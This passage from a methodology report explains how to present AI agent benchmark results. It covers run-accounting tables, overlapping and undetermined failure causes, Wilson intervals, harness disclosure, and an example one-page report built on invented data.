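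A bar chart that covers only failures leaves out the pass rate, and sometimes it counts something other than failed runs. *APEX-SWE* (2026) attributes 38% of "failure signals" on one group of tasks to bad handling of context, 28% to insufficient verification, 18% to infrastructure and 16% to execution. If a run can produce several signals, 38% is not the share of failed runs that handled context badly.

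The category names also need definitions. Most of the infrastructure category in *APEX-SWE* consists of repeated tool errors. The paper reports, for example, that nearly half of DeepSeek V3.2's calls to a file viewer failed because the model kept formatting the arguments incorrectly. Under this report's definitions, those would usually be model errors.

A run-accounting table lists every run started and what happened to it. Liu and colleagues used one for Accelerate Bench. Such a table omits little if it has a column for each system. A flow diagram shows the same information in order, from planned runs to scored ones.

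*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers for such a diagram. Its agents predict how a set of laboratory experiments will rank on a measured outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Thirteen systems each attempted 100 public tasks once.

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,300 |
| Ended in a safety refusal | −130 |
| Stopped under the rules on looking up answers | −10 |
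| Left no submission | −4 |
| Reached the memory limit | −1 |
| Scored | 1,155 |

The scored runs include 94 whose files were in the wrong format but from which a script could recover the rankings. The team reran interrupted attempts once, so the flow starts after those reruns.

Overall coverage is 89%, but two models account for 125 of the 130 refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 has scores on only 44 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 30. If every run without a valid file scores −1, Opus 5.5 averages −0.329 and comes second to last. On the tasks it completed, it has the highest average, 0.478 after adjusting for task difficulty. Tu and colleagues print the number of scored tasks beside each average, so readers can see that the 0.478 covers less than half of the benchmark.

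They also used the other systems' scores to check whether the missing tasks were unusually hard or easy. The eleven systems with few refusals scored only 0.023 lower on the tasks that Opus 5.5 refused than on the tasks it completed, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.055. The other systems scored 0.178 higher on the five tasks missing for Kimi-K3.1-Pro than on its other tasks, so the missing tasks were easier and Kimi's average slightly understates its ability. Any evaluator who has tested several systems on the same tasks can make this comparison without new runs.

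If there is no room for a flow diagram, a fraction next to each score conveys the most important part of the breakdown. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, prints the number of scored runs out of the total. Of 1,991 runs, 1,911 had an ordinary score, 56 scored zero because they left nothing to grade, and 24 had no score. Coverage is 98.8% if the 56 zeros count as scored runs and 96.0% otherwise. In some of those 56 runs the agent had saved no work, while in others the work was lost when the run ended, which could be an infrastructure error.

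Evaluators can make such choices reversible by keeping the categories separate in the results file. *Benchy* (2026) proposes a format that does this. In one example, 96 of 100 test items are valid, 2 have invalid outputs and 2 have execution errors. The score is 0.86, with both kinds of problem counted as zero. A reader who wants to exclude the execution errors can divide 86 by 98 to get 0.878.

### Overlapping and unknown causes

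A grid of causes by model is useful when a run can have several causes, because its cells don't have to add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues reviewed 154 failed runs for faults at five stages of the work. Each cell of their grid has three counts: runs where the evidence supported a fault, runs where the reviewer observed none, and runs where the evidence was insufficient. The table adds up the cells for the 84 failures in which the agent could operate the application.

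| Fault | Supported | Not observed | Unknown | Possible share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not gather the relevant evidence | 59 | 22 | 3 | 70–74% |
| Misread the evidence | 20 | 50 | 14 | 24–40% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 14 | 50 | 20 | 17–40% |
| Made a wrong or incomplete repair | 61 | 6 | 17 | 73–93% |
| Did not check the repair fully | 82 | 2 | 0 | 98% |

The last column gives a low figure, which assumes that none of the unknown cases had the fault, and a high figure, which assumes that all of them did. For misdiagnosis, the high figure is more than double the low one, so a chart that left out the unknowns would look far more precise than the evidence. The 84 failures have 236 supported labels in total, because one run can have several. A stacked bar or pie chart can't show this properly, but separate bars can, with a note in the title that one run may appear in more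 than one bar.

Reviewers found incomplete checking in 98% of failures, but also in 36 of 41 successful runs (88%). A column for successful runs would stop readers from treating incomplete checking as the cause of nearly every failure.

The full grid has a row for each model in each type of software, with at most two failures per cell. A fault in both failures is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra failed 12 web tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 36, but the reviewers read two failures from each. An estimate of how common a fault is among all failures should therefore count each reviewed Astra failure 6 times and each reviewed Sonnet failure 18 times. Wang and colleagues present the stage labels as exploratory, partly because two reviewers agreed about misdiagnosis on only 2 of 32 runs.

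A single-cause chart needs an "undetermined" segment for unclear failures, even if that segment is large. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) audits 50 unsuccessful runs on WebArena Verified, a set of web browsing tasks. It identifies nine parser or interface failures, treats the labels on another 37 as too coarse for firm conclusions, and lists four as having insufficient records. An accurate chart would show 18% with a known cause and 82% undetermined. The audit found no hidden faults in the test environment, but even a random sample of 50 with no such faults would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

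### Intervals

If $x$ of $n$ runs have a given cause and $\hat p=x/n$, the Wilson interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler formula used in earlier sections, it gives sensible results for small counts and never goes below zero. In the two-system example, the rate of model errors over all runs is between 13% and 29% for A and between 9% and 23% for B. B's model errors are fewer in this sample, but the difference could be due to chance.

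The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so they provide less information. With $k$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the evaluator can replace $n$ with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For 200 runs on 100 tasks with $\rho=0.5$, the effective number of runs is 133. Another method is to resample the tasks many times, keeping each task's runs together, and see how much each rate varies.

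The caption should state which kinds of variation an interval includes. Liu and colleagues resampled the 32 tasks of Accelerate Bench and estimated Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol at between 0.1 and 18.2 points. That interval reflects only the choice of tasks. In separate experiments, GPT-6 Astra's total score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs of the benchmark, so a lead whose interval barely excludes zero might not hold if the benchmark were run again.

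Disagreement between the people who assign causes adds uncertainty. The simplest way to show it is to calculate one breakdown from each person's labels and report both.

### What to publish with the chart

Both a benchmark's name and its version are needed to identify a test. Hy3 scored 9.8% on version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench and 25.5% on version 1.1, which had clearer instructions, revised verifiers and a different evaluation platform. Liu and colleagues never combine scores from the two versions.

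The report should identify the harness too. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose how the harness builds the model's context, handles its tool calls and checks its output. They accept either fixed-harness or factorial comparisons of models. Their categories of harness changes also work as a checklist: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability and verification.

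If the evaluator has changed the harness's settings, a report needs to list those changes as well as the harness's name and version. The Terminus-2 harness, for example, normally summarises old history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain. Buchanan and colleagues raised this threshold to about 131,000 tokens for two open models after seeing runs in which the summary came too late to leave room for another step. They list such changes for each system, which lets others repeat the test.

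Zhang and colleagues write that evaluators rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant. Some recent papers disclose more. Tu and colleagues, for example, give the exact versions of both harnesses, the machine's resources, the eight-hour limit and the rerun rule. A leaderboard or product announcement has less space, but it can link to the same details.

Counting runs by outcome takes almost no effort because the logs already contain the information. Reading transcripts takes longer, but evaluators can read a sample, as Wang and colleagues did when they reviewed 214 of 2,040 runs. Repeated runs can also be expensive. *Science Prediction Universe* spent about $17,100 on 1,300 runs, so it measured variation with five repeats on 29 of the tasks instead of repeating everything.

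Companies that want to keep their prompts and harness code secret can still publish the version, limits, rerun rule, coverage and counts by cause. They can also publish a second score from a public harness so that outsiders can compare the model with others. But without the prompts, outsiders can't check whether a failure labelled "model error" really came from a bad instruction.

### A one-page report

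The following report uses the 200-run example from the section on lost runs. The system, its settings and the causes are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how often the complete system succeeds, and why it fails |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1, all 100 tasks, two runs per task |
| Model | Model M, October release, high reasoning effort, developer's own API, 3–7 November |
| Harness | Harness H 3.1, default settings; prompts and tool list published with the results |
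| Limits | 30 minutes; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, container stopped at 12 GB; 20 runs per machine |
| Rerun rule | One rerun after an API outage or failed container start; a script decides without access to grades |
| Runs started | 231: 200 first attempts and 31 reruns, of which 16 also broke |
| Coverage | 184 of 200 (92.0%) |
| Pass rate | 52.0% of planned runs; 56.5% of scored runs; 52.0–60.0% possible without losses |
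| Task checks | Reference solutions passed on all tasks; two engineers confirmed the task defects |
| Labels | One engineer read all 80 scored failures; another read a random 30 without seeing the first labels, and they agreed on 25 |
| Effect of disagreement | In those 30, one reader found 14 failures due to the model alone and the other found 12 |

| Outcome | Wrong result | Timeout | All runs | Share of planned runs (95% interval) | Share of scored failures |
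|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | – | – | 104 | 52% (44–60%) | – |
| Model error only | 33 | 5 | 38 | 19% (13–26%) | 47.5% |
| Model and workflow errors | 9 | 1 | 10 | 5% (2–10%) | 12.5% |
| Undetermined | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6% (3–11%) | 15.0% |
| Workflow error only | 9 | 5 | 14 | 7% (4–13%) | 17.5% |
| Task defect | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3% (1–7%) | 7.5% |
| Lost to infrastructure errors | – | – | 16 | 8% (4–14%) | – |
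| Total | 66 | 14 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The intervals use an effective sample of 133 runs and do not include disagreement about the labels.

The main chart would be a single bar of 200 runs, divided into segments in the same order as the table, each labeled with its count. Putting the shared and undetermined failures between the model and workflow segments lets readers see the possible range for either cause. Model errors contributed to at least 48 failures, and to 60 if they played a part in every undetermined one. For workflow errors, the range is 24 to 36.
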